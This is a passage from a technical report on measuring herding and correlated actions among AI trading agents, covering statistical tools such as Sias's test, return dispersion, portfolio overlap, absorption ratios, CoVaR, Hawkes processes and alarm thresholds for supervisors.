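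The Lakonishok measure treats each window separately, so it gives the same reading when 70 agents buy at once as when 10 buy at the start of the window and 60 follow. Sias (2004), in *Institutional Herding*, looked for this kind of following by comparing consecutive periods. He calculated the share of active investors that bought each asset in the current period and in the previous one, then correlated the two sets of shares across assets. A positive correlation means that investors tend to buy the assets that investors bought in the previous period.

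Some of those buyers may simply be finishing an order that they started earlier, so Sias split the correlation. Write d as 1 if an agent bought the asset and 0 if it sold, and subtract the average share of buyers in that window. Then multiply each agent's result in this window by each agent's result in the last:

correlation = C × sum over assets of [sum over n and m of (d_n,now - avg_now)(d_m,before - avg_before) / (N_now N_before)]

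N_now and N_before are the numbers of agents active in the asset in each window. C is 1 / [(J - 1) s_now s_before], where J is the number of assets and s_now and s_before are the standard deviations of the buying shares across assets in each window. The products in which n and m are the same agent measure how far agents follow their own earlier trades, and the other products measure how far they follow one another's.

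For example, suppose the average share of buyers is 0.5 in both windows. In the first minute, only agent A trades a certain asset, and it buys. In the next minute, A and B both buy it. A's repeat purchase adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the inner sum, and so does B's purchase after A's. Half of the apparent following in this asset is therefore A continuing its own order.

The split was similar in real data. *Pension Fund Equity Performance* (Bonetti, 2021) applied the test to monthly holdings that 44 Dutch pension funds and 18 asset managers reported to their supervisor between 2009 and 2018. For shares that at least three of them traded, the correlation was 0.197. Funds repeating their own trades accounted for 0.097 of this and funds following other funds for 0.100, so herding would have looked about twice as strong without the split.

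To find which funds followed others, Bonetti then regressed each fund's trades in each month on the previous month's trades by all the other funds. The other funds' trades explained only 4 percent of the variation on average, but more than 18 percent for the top 5 percent of funds, and the same seven funds repeatedly ranked among the strongest followers. A supervisor could use this method to find the agents most likely to join a wave of selling.

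"Following" here means only that one agent acted after another. If two operators run the same model on the same news feed, but one uses a slower server, the slower agent will appear to follow the faster one even though neither can observe the other. Sias thought institutions were inferring information from one another's trades, but the correlation alone can't establish that.

The test can also miss the fastest and most dangerous events. If every agent sells within one window and then stops, the next window has no trades to correlate with those sales. Bonetti's version also left out first purchases and complete sales of a holding. That may suit a study of pension funds, but a supervisor looking for a fire sale would have to include complete sales.

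### Reading herding from prices alone

Some tests need no records of who traded. Christie and Huang proposed one in *Following the Pied Piper* (1995) based on return dispersion. This measures how widely individual shares' returns are scattered around the market's return on the same day. Shares differ in their sensitivity to the market, so a large market move should normally spread their returns further apart. If investors abandon their own views of each company and follow the market, returns should bunch together. Christie and Huang found no bunching in daily or monthly American returns, even during extreme falls.

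Chang, Cheng and Khorana developed the test further in 2000. *Herding, Momentum, and Reversal in China's A-Share Market* (2026) sets out their method, which first measures dispersion as the average absolute gap between each share's return R_i and the market's return R_m:

CSAD = (1 / n) × sum of |R_i - R_m|

and then fits a curve across many days:

CSAD = alpha + beta1 |R_m| + beta2 R_m^2 + error

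If each share always moves by a fixed multiple of the market's move, dispersion grows in proportion to the market's move and beta2 is zero. A clearly negative beta2 means that dispersion grows less than proportionally, or shrinks, during large market moves.

If three shares normally move by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times the market, a 2 percent market fall lowers them by 1, 2 and 3 percent, and their average gap from the market is 0.67 percentage points. A 4 percent fall should double that gap to 1.33. If the shares instead fall 3.5, 4 and 4.5 percent, the gap is only 0.33, and a curve through zero and the two observed gaps, 0.67 and 0.33, has a beta2 of -0.125.

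This test can't distinguish AI agents from people because prices don't show who traded. The shares in the example would have the same returns whether a thousand agents, a thousand pension savers or one large bank had sold them. The 2026 study of Chinese shares describes a negative beta2 as "consistent with correlated trading". The evidence doesn't support a stronger claim, since news that affects every company equally could also bunch their returns.

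A test based on prices can also miss mild herding. Each share moves partly for reasons specific to it, which keeps dispersion above zero on quiet days and bends the curve slightly upward even when nobody herds. Beta2 therefore starts above zero, and mild herding may not make it negative.

A test for returns bunching together during large market moves would have been particularly unsuited to August 2007, when the funds' forced trades pushed returns apart while the market as a whole hardly moved. Return dispersion is easy to calculate and can serve as a check on the whole market, but it can't replace a record of agents' actions.

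### Overlapping holdings

The August 2007 losses spread through positions that the funds already shared, so it makes sense to measure what agents hold as well as what they do. Jaccard similarity is the number of assets that two agents both hold, divided by the number that at least one of them holds. Cosine similarity also takes account of amounts. If a_k and b_k are the shares of each agent's portfolio in asset k, it is

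cosine = sum of a_k b_k / sqrt[(sum of a_k^2)(sum of b_k^2)]

Both measures equal 0 when two agents hold nothing in common. Cosine equals 1 when they hold the same things in the same proportions, while the other measure equals 1 when they hold the same things in any proportions. The two measures can therefore rank pairs of agents in opposite orders. Suppose agent A has 90 percent of its money in a bank and 10 percent in an oil company, B has 10 percent in the bank and 90 percent in the oil company, and C has 90 percent in the bank and 10 percent in a retailer.

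| Pair | Jaccard | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| A and C | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| B and C | 0.33 | 0.11 |

A and B have a Jaccard similarity of 1 because they own the same two assets. But if A has to sell its portfolio, C will lose far more than B, because nearly all of C's money is in the bank that A is selling. Cosine is therefore the better choice for market risk. It also handles short positions: if one agent has sold short exactly what another owns, their cosine is -1. Jaccard suits cases where merely having an item creates the exposure, such as a software package with a security flaw.

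Overlap needs a baseline. Two agents that each pick 10 assets at random will have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.05 if they choose from 100 assets, but about 0.33 if they choose from 20. Two agents that both track a market index will have a cosine near 1, though neither has made an unusual choice. Subtracting the index's weights from both portfolios before comparing them leaves only their departures from the market.

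A more basic limitation is that holdings don't determine actions. Two agents may own the same shares but have very different limits on losses, so that only one sells when prices fall. Two copies of one model may start with different portfolios but respond to the same headline in the same way. Cosine also ignores the size of the portfolios and how easily the market could absorb a sale. But unlike measures of trading, overlap is something a supervisor can calculate before anyone sells. In July 2007, it might have shown how crowded the funds' positions were.

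### When every system fails the same person

Many decisions have no price and no buyer or seller. A bank's system may refuse a loan, and an employer's system may reject an applicant. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), proposed a measure for these cases. They call the problem outcome homogenisation, meaning that the same people get a bad result from every system they encounter. The ratio is

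homogenisation = (share of people whom all systems fail) / (f1 × f2 × ... × fk)

where f1 to fk are the failure rates of the k systems. The denominator is the share of people whom all of them would fail if their failures were independent. If three lenders each refuse 20 percent of applicants, independence predicts that 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 percent will be refused by all three. If the real figure is 5 percent, the ratio is 6.25.

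In their experiments, systems trained on the same data reliably had more homogeneous outcomes. Results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks) and depended heavily on how the model was adapted.

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues applied the approach to commercial products in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023). They examined systems that classified text, images and speech, using 11 datasets, and found that some people's inputs were misclassified by every available system. When one system improved, it mostly helped people whom a competing system already classified correctly. This early work covers classifiers, which only label an input, so it provides little evidence of how often today's agents fail together, but it shows that the calculation is practical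 when several companies' systems have processed the same cases.

The ratio is hard to compare across settings because its maximum depends on the failure rates and the number of systems. Three identical lenders that each refuse 20 percent of applicants have a ratio of 0.2 / 0.008 = 25. Three identical lenders that each refuse half have a ratio of 4, although they agree just as completely. For applicants to ten positions in the pymetrics hiring data, the ratio is about 240 and its maximum is about 2,600.

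Rare failures inflate the ratio in a similar way. For two systems with the same failure rate f, the ratio equals 1 + rho (1 - f) / f. A rho of 0.25 gives a ratio of 2 when each system fails 20 percent of people, and about 26 when each fails 1 percent. Reports of the ratio should therefore include the failure rates and rho. As with any raw measure of agreement, a ratio above 1 may partly reflect cases that are difficult for every system.

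Requiring every system to fail is also too strict for large agent populations. If 999 of 1,000 agents withdraw their clients' money from a bank and one doesn't, the ratio is zero. A supervisor could instead measure how often at least 80 percent of agents take the harmful action, and divide that by how often this would happen if the agents acted independently.

### What each measure requires

A supervisor who has only market prices can calculate just one of these measures. The others require records that identify each agent or system.

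| Measure | What it detects | What it misses | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakonishok measure and its corrections | Agents crowding onto one side of an asset in one window | The size of trades; a rush across all assets, unless p comes from a calmer period | Each agent's identity and whether it was a net buyer or seller of each asset |
| Sias's test | Buying or selling that continues from one window to the next, split into repeats and following | A rush that starts and ends in one window; the reason one agent acted later | The same records over consecutive windows, with identifiers that don't change |
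| Return dispersion | Returns bunching together during large market moves | Who traded; crowded positions that push prices apart | Prices only |
| Overlap of holdings | Positions that several agents might have to sell together | Whether and when the agents will sell | Each agent's list of assets for Jaccard, and the amounts as well for cosine |
| Outcome-homogenisation ratio | People or cases that every system fails | Failures by nearly all systems; the difference between hard cases and shared flaws | Every system's decision on the same people or cases |

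## Turning the measures into a live system-wide reading

A single value of rho describes a window of time that has already ended. To give warning, a supervisor must recalculate it every minute or so as agents come and go. Comparing every pair becomes impractical as the number of agents grows, since a thousand agents form 499,500 pairs and a million form about 500 billion. However, the supervisor needs only one total per window to calculate the effective number of agents.

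### The effective number from one total

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, sets out the method alongside a simulation of AI agents that manage clients' investments. Each platform standardises its agents' actions, which means taking an agent's net order in the current window, subtracting its usual average and dividing by its usual standard deviation. The result, z_i, has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The supervisor adds up the z's of all N agents to get S. The variance of that sum contains N variances of 1 and N(N - 1) covariances that average rho, so

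E[S^2] = N + N(N - 1) rho

E[S^2] = N [1 + (N - 1) rho]

N^2 / E[S^2] = N / [1 + (N - 1) rho] = N_eff

The supervisor estimates E[S^2], the long-run average of S squared, by averaging S squared over the last T windows. If that average is 50,950 for 1,000 agents, the effective number is 1,000,000 / 50,950, or about 20, and rho is 0.05. The same calculation gives the excess correlation when the supervisor standardises the regression residuals instead of the raw orders.

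That recipe leaves open how to define "usual." Suppose money flows into the market and 1,000 independent agents each buy, on average, a tenth of a standard deviation more than they used to. S now averages 100, its square averages 11,000, and the effective number falls from 1,000 to 91, even though only the inflow connects the agents. The averages that define "usual" therefore need updating, but slowly enough that a real wave of selling doesn't soon count as usual.

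Higher trading volume can also be mistaken for correlation. If every agent starts placing orders five times their normal size, S squared rises 25-fold even when the agents remain independent. To correct for this, each platform also reports the sum of its agents' squared z's, and the supervisor divides the average of S squared by the average of that sum. A general rise in volume cancels out, which leaves 1 + (N - 1) rho.

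Standardising also gives the smallest agent as much weight as the largest. To weight agents by their shares of volume, w_i, the supervisor sums w_i z_i across agents instead. The effective number is then 1 divided by the average square of that total. For independent agents, this equals 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares.

### Speed against precision

The estimate has a relative standard error of about sqrt(2 / T). If S follows a normal distribution with variance v, then S squared has mean v and variance 2v^2, so its average over T independent windows has a standard error of v sqrt(2 / T). Each window supplies one value of S no matter how many agents contribute, so a million agents don't give a more precise estimate than a thousand.

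| Windows averaged | Relative error | Time needed with one-minute windows | Time needed with daily windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 32% | 20 minutes | About a month |
| 250 | 9% | About 4 hours | About a year |
| 750 | 5% | About two trading days | About three years |

Kohli checked the formula with 300 simulations, each of 2,000 agents over 750 periods. With rho at 0.3, the formula predicted an error of 5.2 percent and the simulations produced 5.0 percent.

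The error would probably be larger with real totals. If S had tails as fat as those of the share index's daily returns in Kohli's data, the error with 250 windows would be about 21 percent instead of 9. Correlation between successive totals would also increase the error. If that correlation were 0.5, 250 windows would contain only as much information as 150 independent ones.

It makes sense to run both a short and a long average of S squared. If the effective number suddenly drops from 20 to 10, the average of S squared doubles. An average over 20 one-minute windows shows the whole change within 20 minutes, and the rise is more than three times its standard error. By then, an average over 250 windows has moved only 8 percent of the way, which is less than one standard error. But if the effective number slips from 20 to about 17, S squared rises by only a fifth. That rise stays well within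 the short average's error however long the supervisor waits, while the long average eventually rises by about 2.2 standard errors.

Another option is to give recent windows more weight:

v_now = L v_before + (1 - L) S_now^2

Here v is the running estimate of E[S^2] and L is a number just below 1. Kohli's simulated agents use this formula with L = 0.94 to track price volatility, following a convention that J.P. Morgan published in the 1990s. If we apply it to S with the same L, the latest window gets 6 percent of the weight, and each window's influence halves after about 11 more windows. The estimate is roughly as precise as a plain average of 32 windows, with an error of 25 percent. Raising L to 0.99 cuts the error to 10 percent but lengthens the half-life to 69 windows. With this formula, an old shock fades gradually, whereas in a plain average it drops out all at once and can make the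 reading jump on a day when nothing happened.

### Finding the common factors

A single total can't show whether the agents form one bloc or several. To check this, a supervisor can borrow the absorption ratio, which Kritzman, Li, Page and Rigobon proposed in 2010. *A Survey of Systemic Risk Analytics* (Bisias, Flood and colleagues, 2012) includes it among the 31 measures it reviews for the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research.

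The ratio relies on principal components analysis. The analyst looks for the weighted combination of agents' actions that varies most, then for the combination that varies most while being uncorrelated with it, and so on. Each combination is a factor, and its variance is an eigenvalue of the table of pairwise correlations. Writing the eigenvalues from largest to smallest as e_1, e_2 and so on, the ratio for the K largest factors is

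AR = (e_1 + ... + e_K) / (e_1 + ... + e_N)

*Global Balance and Systemic Risk in Financial Correlation Networks* (2024) notes that the denominator equals N, the number of series, when each series has a variance of 1. Kritzman and colleagues applied the ratio to 51 American industries, using 500 days of returns and setting K to about a fifth of N.

If every pair of agents has the same positive correlation, the largest factor gives every agent equal weight. Each row of the correlation table contains a single 1 and N - 1 copies of rho, so multiplying the table by a column of ones produces 1 + (N - 1) rho in every row. That number is the largest eigenvalue. Dividing it by N gives

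share of the first factor = [1 + (N - 1) rho] / N = 1 / N_eff

At a rho of 0.05, the first factor of 1,000 agents carries 5.1 percent of the variance, and 1 / 0.051 is about 20.

The two figures diverge when the correlations are unequal. In the earlier example of ten unrelated providers with 100 identical agents each, the effective number is 10, and ten factors carry all the variance, 10 percent each. If the same average correlation is spread evenly over all 1,000 agents, the effective number is still 10 and the first factor still carries 10 percent, but the first ten together carry only 10.8 percent. A supervisor who had only the total couldn't tell these two markets apart, although a faulty update from one provider would reach only a tenth of the agents in the first market.

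The difference is larger when agents form opposing blocs. If 500 identical agents always buy when 500 others sell, S is always zero and the effective number is infinite, yet the first factor accounts for 100 percent of the variance. The market looks calm while both blocs trade, but if one stops, nothing offsets the other's orders.

*How much diversification potential is there in a single market?* (2015) cites earlier work showing that the first factor's share can rise because of higher correlations among a few assets or across the whole market. The factor's weights help distinguish these cases. If the squares of the weights add up to 1, then 1 divided by the sum of their fourth powers is roughly the number of agents involved. The result is 1,000 when 1,000 agents have equal weights, and 200 when 200 agents share all the weight equally.

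Noise is a much worse problem for the absorption ratio than for the total. With 1,000 fully independent agents, every true eigenvalue is 1. But 250 windows contain too little information to separate 1,000 series, so chance alignments look like factors. In 1967 the mathematicians Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out how far chance spreads the estimates. The largest comes out near

(1 + sqrt(N / T))^2 = (1 + sqrt(1,000 / 250))^2 = 9

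so an estimated eigenvalue below about 9 may be pure noise. Some 750 of the estimates are zero and the rest lie between 1 and 9. Kritzman and colleagues' choice of a fifth of the factors would then produce an absorption ratio of about 92 percent for agents that have nothing in common, when the true figure is 20 percent.

Estimates of even real factors tend to be too large. With a rho of 0.01, the true first eigenvalue is about 11, but the estimate tends to be about 15, which would imply 65 effective agents instead of 91. *Bayesian Analysis of Spiked Covariance Models* (2024) proposes a correction for this bias and applies it to the absorption ratio of S&P 500 shares. The estimated number of large factors stayed close to one in stable periods but became much less certain in financial crises. A supervisor would therefore be least sure how many blocs there were during a crisis.

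Grouping the agents first is a simple remedy. If the supervisor adds up orders by model version and analyses 20 groups instead of 1,000 agents, the noise limit falls from 9 to about 1.6. The total S can then provide the fast reading, and the absorption ratio over groups can provide a slower check on its structure.

Principal component analysis also treats an agent's response to a factor as proportional to the factor's size, which is wrong for agents with a loss limit. *Detecting Changes in Asset Co-Movement Using the Autoencoder Reconstruction Ratio* (2020) instead uses a neural network that compresses the returns of all assets into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the returns from those numbers. The measure is the squared error of the rebuilt returns divided by the sum of the squared original returns. A low value means that a few common influences explain most of the movement. The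 study used high-frequency returns over intervals from five minutes to a week. Such a network could in principle learn that many agents do nothing until a price falls 5 percent and then all sell, if its training data included such an event.

### Agreement that appears only under stress

In Kohli's data on 20 large American companies from 1990 to 2022, the average correlation between two shares was 0.18 on calm days and 0.48 on the most volatile ones. The formula for the effective number shows that the 20 shares behaved like about 4.5 independent ones in calm markets and like two under stress. An average over all days would have hidden this change. Economists have developed several measures that use only data from the bad days.

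Adrian and Brunnermeier (2011), in *CoVaR*, start from value at risk, the loss that a firm exceeds only a given percentage of the time, such as 1 percent. CoVaR is the value at risk of the whole financial system when one firm is in distress. Writing X_i for the firm's return, X_sys for the system's and q for the chosen percentage, CoVaR is the level at which

Pr(X_sys ≤ CoVaR, given X_i = VaR_i) = q

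The more useful figure is Delta CoVaR, the gap between this and the same calculation when the firm is having a typical week. An ordinary regression would estimate how the system's average return varies with the firm's. Adrian and Brunnermeier instead use quantile regression, which fits a line to the worst q percent boundary of the system's returns. If b is the slope of that line,

Delta CoVaR = b (VaR_i at q - median of X_i)

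They fitted it to weekly share prices from 1986 to 2010, quarterly accounts and market indicators such as interest rates.

For agents, the obvious substitute for a return is a net order. Suppose the agents running on one model version have a median net order of zero and sell at least $40 million in their worst 1 percent of minutes. If b is 2.5, the other agents' 1 percent boundary is $100 million lower when this group is selling $40 million than when its net order is zero. The system total is best calculated without the group, because a large group would otherwise appear to influence itself.

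A firm can have a high Delta CoVaR without causing another firm's losses. Adrian and Brunnermeier wanted the measure to pick up firms that are "systemic as part of a herd", since 100 institutions acting identically can be as dangerous as a single institution formed by merging them. A tiny operator would have a high Delta CoVaR if it ran the same model as thousands of others, even though removing it would change nothing. Delta CoVaR is therefore useful for identifying operators that behave alike, but it would be a poor basis for fining them.

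Marginal expected shortfall is easier to calculate. Bisias and colleagues define it as a firm's average return on the 5 percent of days when the market did worst:

MES_i = (1 / number of worst days) × sum of R_i over those days

A year of daily returns is enough, though it contains only about 13 such days. The equivalent measure for agents is a group's average net order during the 5 percent of minutes when total selling was heaviest. The groups' averages add up to the average for all agents. If agents sold an average of $10 million a minute in those minutes, and agents on one model version sold $3 million of that, the version accounted for 30 percent of the selling. If it normally accounts for 10 percent of trading, its share of the heaviest selling is three times its usual share of trading.

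SRISK brings in the firm's ability to survive. Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, measure how much capital a firm would lack after a severe market decline. If D is its debt, W the market value of its shares, k the fraction of its assets that it should hold as capital, and LRMES the fraction of its share value that it would expect to lose in the decline, then

SRISK = k D - (1 - k) W (1 - LRMES)

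A bank with debt of 90, shares worth 10, a required fraction of 8 percent and an expected loss of half its share value would be short by 7.2 - 4.6 = 2.6. SRISK therefore requires balance sheets as well as prices. Analysts usually set negative results to zero, but the Federal Reserve (2020) found that SRISK was generally still too low. Averaging can cause this kind of error. A firm that is 10 short in half of all crashes and has 10 to spare in the other half has an average shortfall of zero.

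An AI agent has no shares or capital of its own. The table gives the nearest equivalents.

| For a bank | For agents | Where the analogy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Return on its shares | Net order, relative to what is usual | Share prices reflect investors' forecasts and can fall before a bank fails; an order is only a record of what the agent did |
| Fall in the market | Heavy total selling by the other agents | Selling does harm only if the market can't absorb it |
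| Capital | The losses an agent can take before its rules force it to sell | An operator can change the rules or the model in seconds |
| Debt | Positions bought with borrowed money | Agents that shop or screen job applicants have none |

The closest equivalent of SRISK for agents is a shortfall of buyers. If a 5 percent price fall would make agents sell $900 million of shares in an hour, and the market can normally absorb $600 million in that time, the shortfall is $300 million. To estimate it, a supervisor would need the agents' loss limits and holdings as well as a record of their orders.

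All these measures depend on rare events. With 250 windows, a 1 percent boundary is estimated from two or three observations. One-minute windows provide more observations but may not add more events. A year of trading has nearly 100,000 of these windows, so the worst 1 percent is nearly 1,000 minutes, but if most of those minutes belong to the same two crashes, the supervisor has in effect observed two events. The agents may also have changed models since the last crash.

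Adrian and Brunnermeier partly address this problem by relating Delta CoVaR to characteristics that are visible in advance, such as a firm's size and how heavily it borrows. A supervisor could do the same with agents' model versions, loss limits and borrowing, to flag a group before it has taken part in any crash.

### Actions that don't coincide

Agents react to the same news at different speeds, so the measured correlation between them shrinks as the time window gets shorter. Economists call this the Epps effect, after Thomas Epps, who found it in share prices in 1979.

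The effect depends on the delay between two agents' responses and the length of the window. If news arrives at a random moment, both responses fall in the same window with probability 1 - delay / window, or never if the delay is longer than the window. With a 35-second delay, that probability is 42 percent for a one-minute window and 88 percent for a five-minute one. A true correlation of 0.60 would therefore appear as 0.25 in the one-minute window and 0.53 in the five-minute one. Operators could make correlated agents look independent by running them on servers of different speeds, without reducing how much they sell over the hour.

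Longer windows reduce the error but delay the reading. In one method that Bisias and colleagues describe, researchers forecast correlations between bank shares using the last price in each 30-minute interval, although those shares traded more than once a second. If a share doesn't trade during an interval, it makes sense to carry the last price forward, because it remains valid until the next trade. An agent's last order shouldn't be carried forward in this way, so a window without an order should count as zero if the agent was running and as missing if it was switched off.

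The supervisor can also keep short windows and multiply each total by the previous one. The product of S_now and S_before includes every case in which one agent acted a window after another, but it also includes agents that continued their own orders. To remove these, each platform must multiply each agent's current value by its previous one and report the sum, which the supervisor subtracts from the product. To count pairs that act one window apart, the supervisor then adds twice the average remainder to the average of S squared.

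#### Tracing movement between groups

Some supervisors will want to know which group tends to move before which. Diebold and Yilmaz's connectedness measure answers this with a model that predicts each series from the recent past of all of them. The analyst then asks how much of the error in forecasting series i over the next H windows comes from surprises in series j. Calling that fraction d_ij, total connectedness is

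C = (1 / N) × sum of d_ij over all pairs where i and j differ

Suppose group A's orders are unpredictable with a variance of 1, and group B's orders equal half of A's previous order plus an independent random term, also with a variance of 1. When the analyst forecasts B two windows ahead, the error has a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and A accounts for 0.25 / 1.25 = 20 percent of it. B accounts for none of A's error, so total connectedness is (20 + 0) / 2 = 10 percent.

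For banks, the usual input is share-price volatility. For agents, it would be a continuous record of net orders. The agents would have to be grouped, because a model of 1,000 separate agents has a million coefficients for each past window it includes, while a model of 20 groups has 400. The result also depends on how the analyst divides up simultaneous surprises, which matters a great deal when agents respond within the same second. As with Sias's test of herding, one agent may follow another only because it reads the same news more slowly.

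#### Modelling bursts

Counting in windows can blur a chain of sales that starts and ends within seconds. A Hawkes process, which the statistician Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971, uses the exact time of each order instead. It assumes that every sale temporarily raises the rate at which further sales arrive:

rate(t) = m + sum over past sales of a exp(-b (t - t_i))

Here m is the rate at which outside causes produce sales, t_i is the time of a past sale, a is the jump in the rate after each sale, and b sets how quickly the jump fades. The ratio n = a / b is the average number of further sales that each sale directly triggers. Each outside sale leads to an average of 1 / (1 - n) sales, including itself and all the later sales in the chain. With m at 20 sales a minute and n at 0.8, the market averages 100 sales a minute. If n rises to 0.9, the average doubles to 200 with no change in m. If n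 is 1 or more, the expected number of sales in the chain grows without limit.

Bisias and colleagues describe a related model that Giesecke and Kim built for corporate defaults, in which each default raises the default rate more when defaults are already frequent. Giesecke and Kim fitted it to firms rated by Moody's between 1970 and 2008. One more default raises the annual rate by about 4 when defaults are running at about 33 a year, but by only 0.6 when they are rare. Agents with loss limits might behave similarly, because each sale in a falling market pushes other agents closer to their limits.

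Kohli measures feedback through prices instead. One regression estimates how far agents' net orders move prices, and another estimates how strongly agents respond to the previous day's price change. The product of the two estimates, k, is the loop gain. Under simple assumptions, an initial price fall grows by a factor of 1 / (1 - k), as in a Hawkes process. But Kohli's main simulation assumes that doubling an order raises its effect on the price by only about 40 percent, so the gain shrinks as selling grows and chains of sales tend to limit themselves. A Hawkes model with a fixed n leaves out this effect and could overestimate how long a burst will last.

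The model could also count news as contagion. If a false report triggers 500 sales in a minute, a model with a constant m has to attribute the cluster to sales triggering one another. Letting m rise after each news item reduces this error. Split orders also look like contagion, so the model should estimate how much a group's sales raise its own rate separately from how much they raise other groups' rates.

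### Setting the alarm

Agents have no long history of crashes to show what a dangerous reading looks like. The practical alternative is to record the indicator through a calm period, with the same agents and windows, and set the alarm at a level it rarely reached. A reading that updates every minute needs a very strict threshold. American share markets are open for 390 minutes a day, so an alarm set at the most extreme 1 percent of calm readings would go off for about four minutes on an average quiet day. At 0.1 percent, it would go off for about two minutes a week. Since neighbouring readings share most of their data, false alarms come in runs, and it is better to count separate episodes than minutes.

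Sampling error limits how sensitive the alarm can be. Suppose the effective number is steady at 20 in calm markets. By chance, an estimate from 20 windows will fall below about 10.6 one time in a hundred, and an estimate from 250 windows will fall below about 16.4 equally often. Alarms set at those levels would therefore have the same false-alarm rate. If the true number then dropped to 10, the 20-window estimate would be below its alarm level only a little over half the time. The 250-window estimate would almost certainly be below its level once all its windows had filled with new data, about four hours later.

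Data from a calm period can be used to set the rate of false alarms, but not the rate of missed ones. In consumer credit, where lenders know which customers defaulted, Bisias and colleagues describe a model that flags likely defaulters. Its designers set the threshold at the point where a small change would alter the rates of true and false positives by equal percentages. No one can yet set a threshold this way for agents. The harm from errors also depends on the response, so an alarm that prompts a phone call can go off more often than one that halts trading.

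The baseline needs updating when operators adopt new models, but continual updating creates a blind spot. Kritzman and colleagues turn the absorption ratio into a signal by comparing its recent level with the past year:

shift = (15-day average - one-year average) / one-year standard deviation

They reported that the worst falls in American share prices followed jumps in this figure, but Apps (2020), in *Application of the Absorption Ratio to Illustrate Financial Connectedness and Interlinkages*, found no early warning for ten European banks and insurers. A shift of this kind can detect only fairly sudden changes. If agents converge on one model slowly over three years, the one-year average rises with them, and the shift may never become large enough to trigger a warning.

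A fixed limit based on what the market can absorb would catch that. If each of 1,000 agents trades one share a minute, the standard deviation of their total order is 1,000 / sqrt(N_eff). Suppose the market can absorb 300 shares a minute without a large price move, and the supervisor wants this to cover a swing of three standard deviations. The standard deviation can then be at most 100 shares, so N_eff must be at least 100. If market makers withdraw and the market can absorb only 150 shares a minute, the same rule requires an N_eff of at least 400. The alarm level should therefore rise as liquidity falls, even if the agents have not changed.

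## Estimating correlation in advance by testing the models

A supervisor without live records of what agents do can instead give many models the same scenarios and correlate their answers. This tests the models rather than the agents that operators build on them, but it can start the day a provider releases a model, before any agent using it has traded.

### How the test works

1. Write several dozen scenarios that an agent might face, such as a share that costs $100, has an estimated fair value of $120 and has been falling for a week. Vary each fact separately from the others, so that a regression can tell their effects apart.
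2. Put every scenario to every model in the same words, several times, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Record each answer as a number, such as shares bought minus shares sold.
3. Subtract what the public facts predict, using the regression described earlier.
4. Correlate the remainders of each pair of models across the scenarios. Do the same for separate runs of one model, which stand in for agents that share it.

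The measured correlation depends on how many times each model answers each scenario. Suppose that half the variance of a model's single answers comes from its consistent tendencies and half from chance, and that two models' tendencies have a correlation of 0.6. Their single answers then have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Averaging five answers per scenario cuts the chance variance from 0.5 to 0.1, which raises the correlation to 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50. The average is better for testing whether two models have the same tendencies, but an agent usually acts on one answer, so 0.30 is the better guide to how correlated their actions would be in a market.

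With 64 scenarios and a true correlation of 0.5, the estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.09, so the estimate for any one pair of models is rough.

### Different models, same scenarios

Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied in the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. They averaged five answers per scenario, removed each model's usual response to the price gap, and correlated what was left for all 21 pairs of models.

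A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021, and averaging over any number of models could not reduce this below 0.010. Rho is the second figure divided by the first, about 0.48. The effective number of such models would therefore be only about two, however many were used.

To see which pairs were most alike, Ross and colleagues next regressed each pair's correlation on the two models' average capability and on whether both came from the same provider. Capability was a strong predictor whether they measured it with MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test (p < 0.001), or with ratings based on people's votes between rival answers (p = 0.001). A shared provider was not a significant predictor in either case (p = 0.28 and 0.39). They conclude that using more providers doesn't address the main cause of correlation, and that better models could make a system riskier.

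The result for providers rests on very little data. The study's appendix lists eight models, two each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Any seven of these include only three pairs from the same company, too few to rule out a sizeable provider effect. The regression also didn't compare copies of one model, which is supervisors' main worry about a shared supplier.

The capability result is stronger, but it also has problems. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model can shift six results at once, and an ordinary significance test treats those as independent evidence. Weaker models may also answer more erratically, which would lower their measured correlations even if their tendencies were just as similar. Because the regression removed only the response to the price gap, two models that both buy rising shares would still count as correlated. A baseline that included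 the trend and the analysts' views might give a much lower figure.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, also compared models from different companies. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the model's probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs and averaged 0.77. By the usual formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, although Spiro's own estimate is 1.3.

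Much of this correlation probably comes from how Spiro measured errors, because the same outcome enters both models' errors. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and independently pick probabilities around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that half the events happen. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25, and each forecaster's guesses add 0.04. The two forecasters' errors then have a correlation of 0.25 / 0.29, or 0.86, even though their guesses are independent.

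All three models overestimated how likely the events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared flaw. The models may have seen some of the outcomes in training, but the correlation barely changed when Spiro left out the 154 most suspicious questions. Spiro also checked whether the site's human forecasters had moved toward the models' answers after the launch of ChatGPT, and found no effect beyond their general movement toward the truth. However, the test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Spiro estimated.

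Other experiments found more variety. *Machine Spirits* (2026) put six agents into a laboratory asset market for fifty periods, and different models behaved very differently. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared models' risky choices and found two clusters, one of models that reason at length before answering and one of conversational models. Correlations between models from different clusters were typically about 0.6 or below. An average over all pairs would hide such clusters, so the full table of correlations is worth publishing.

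### Copies of one model

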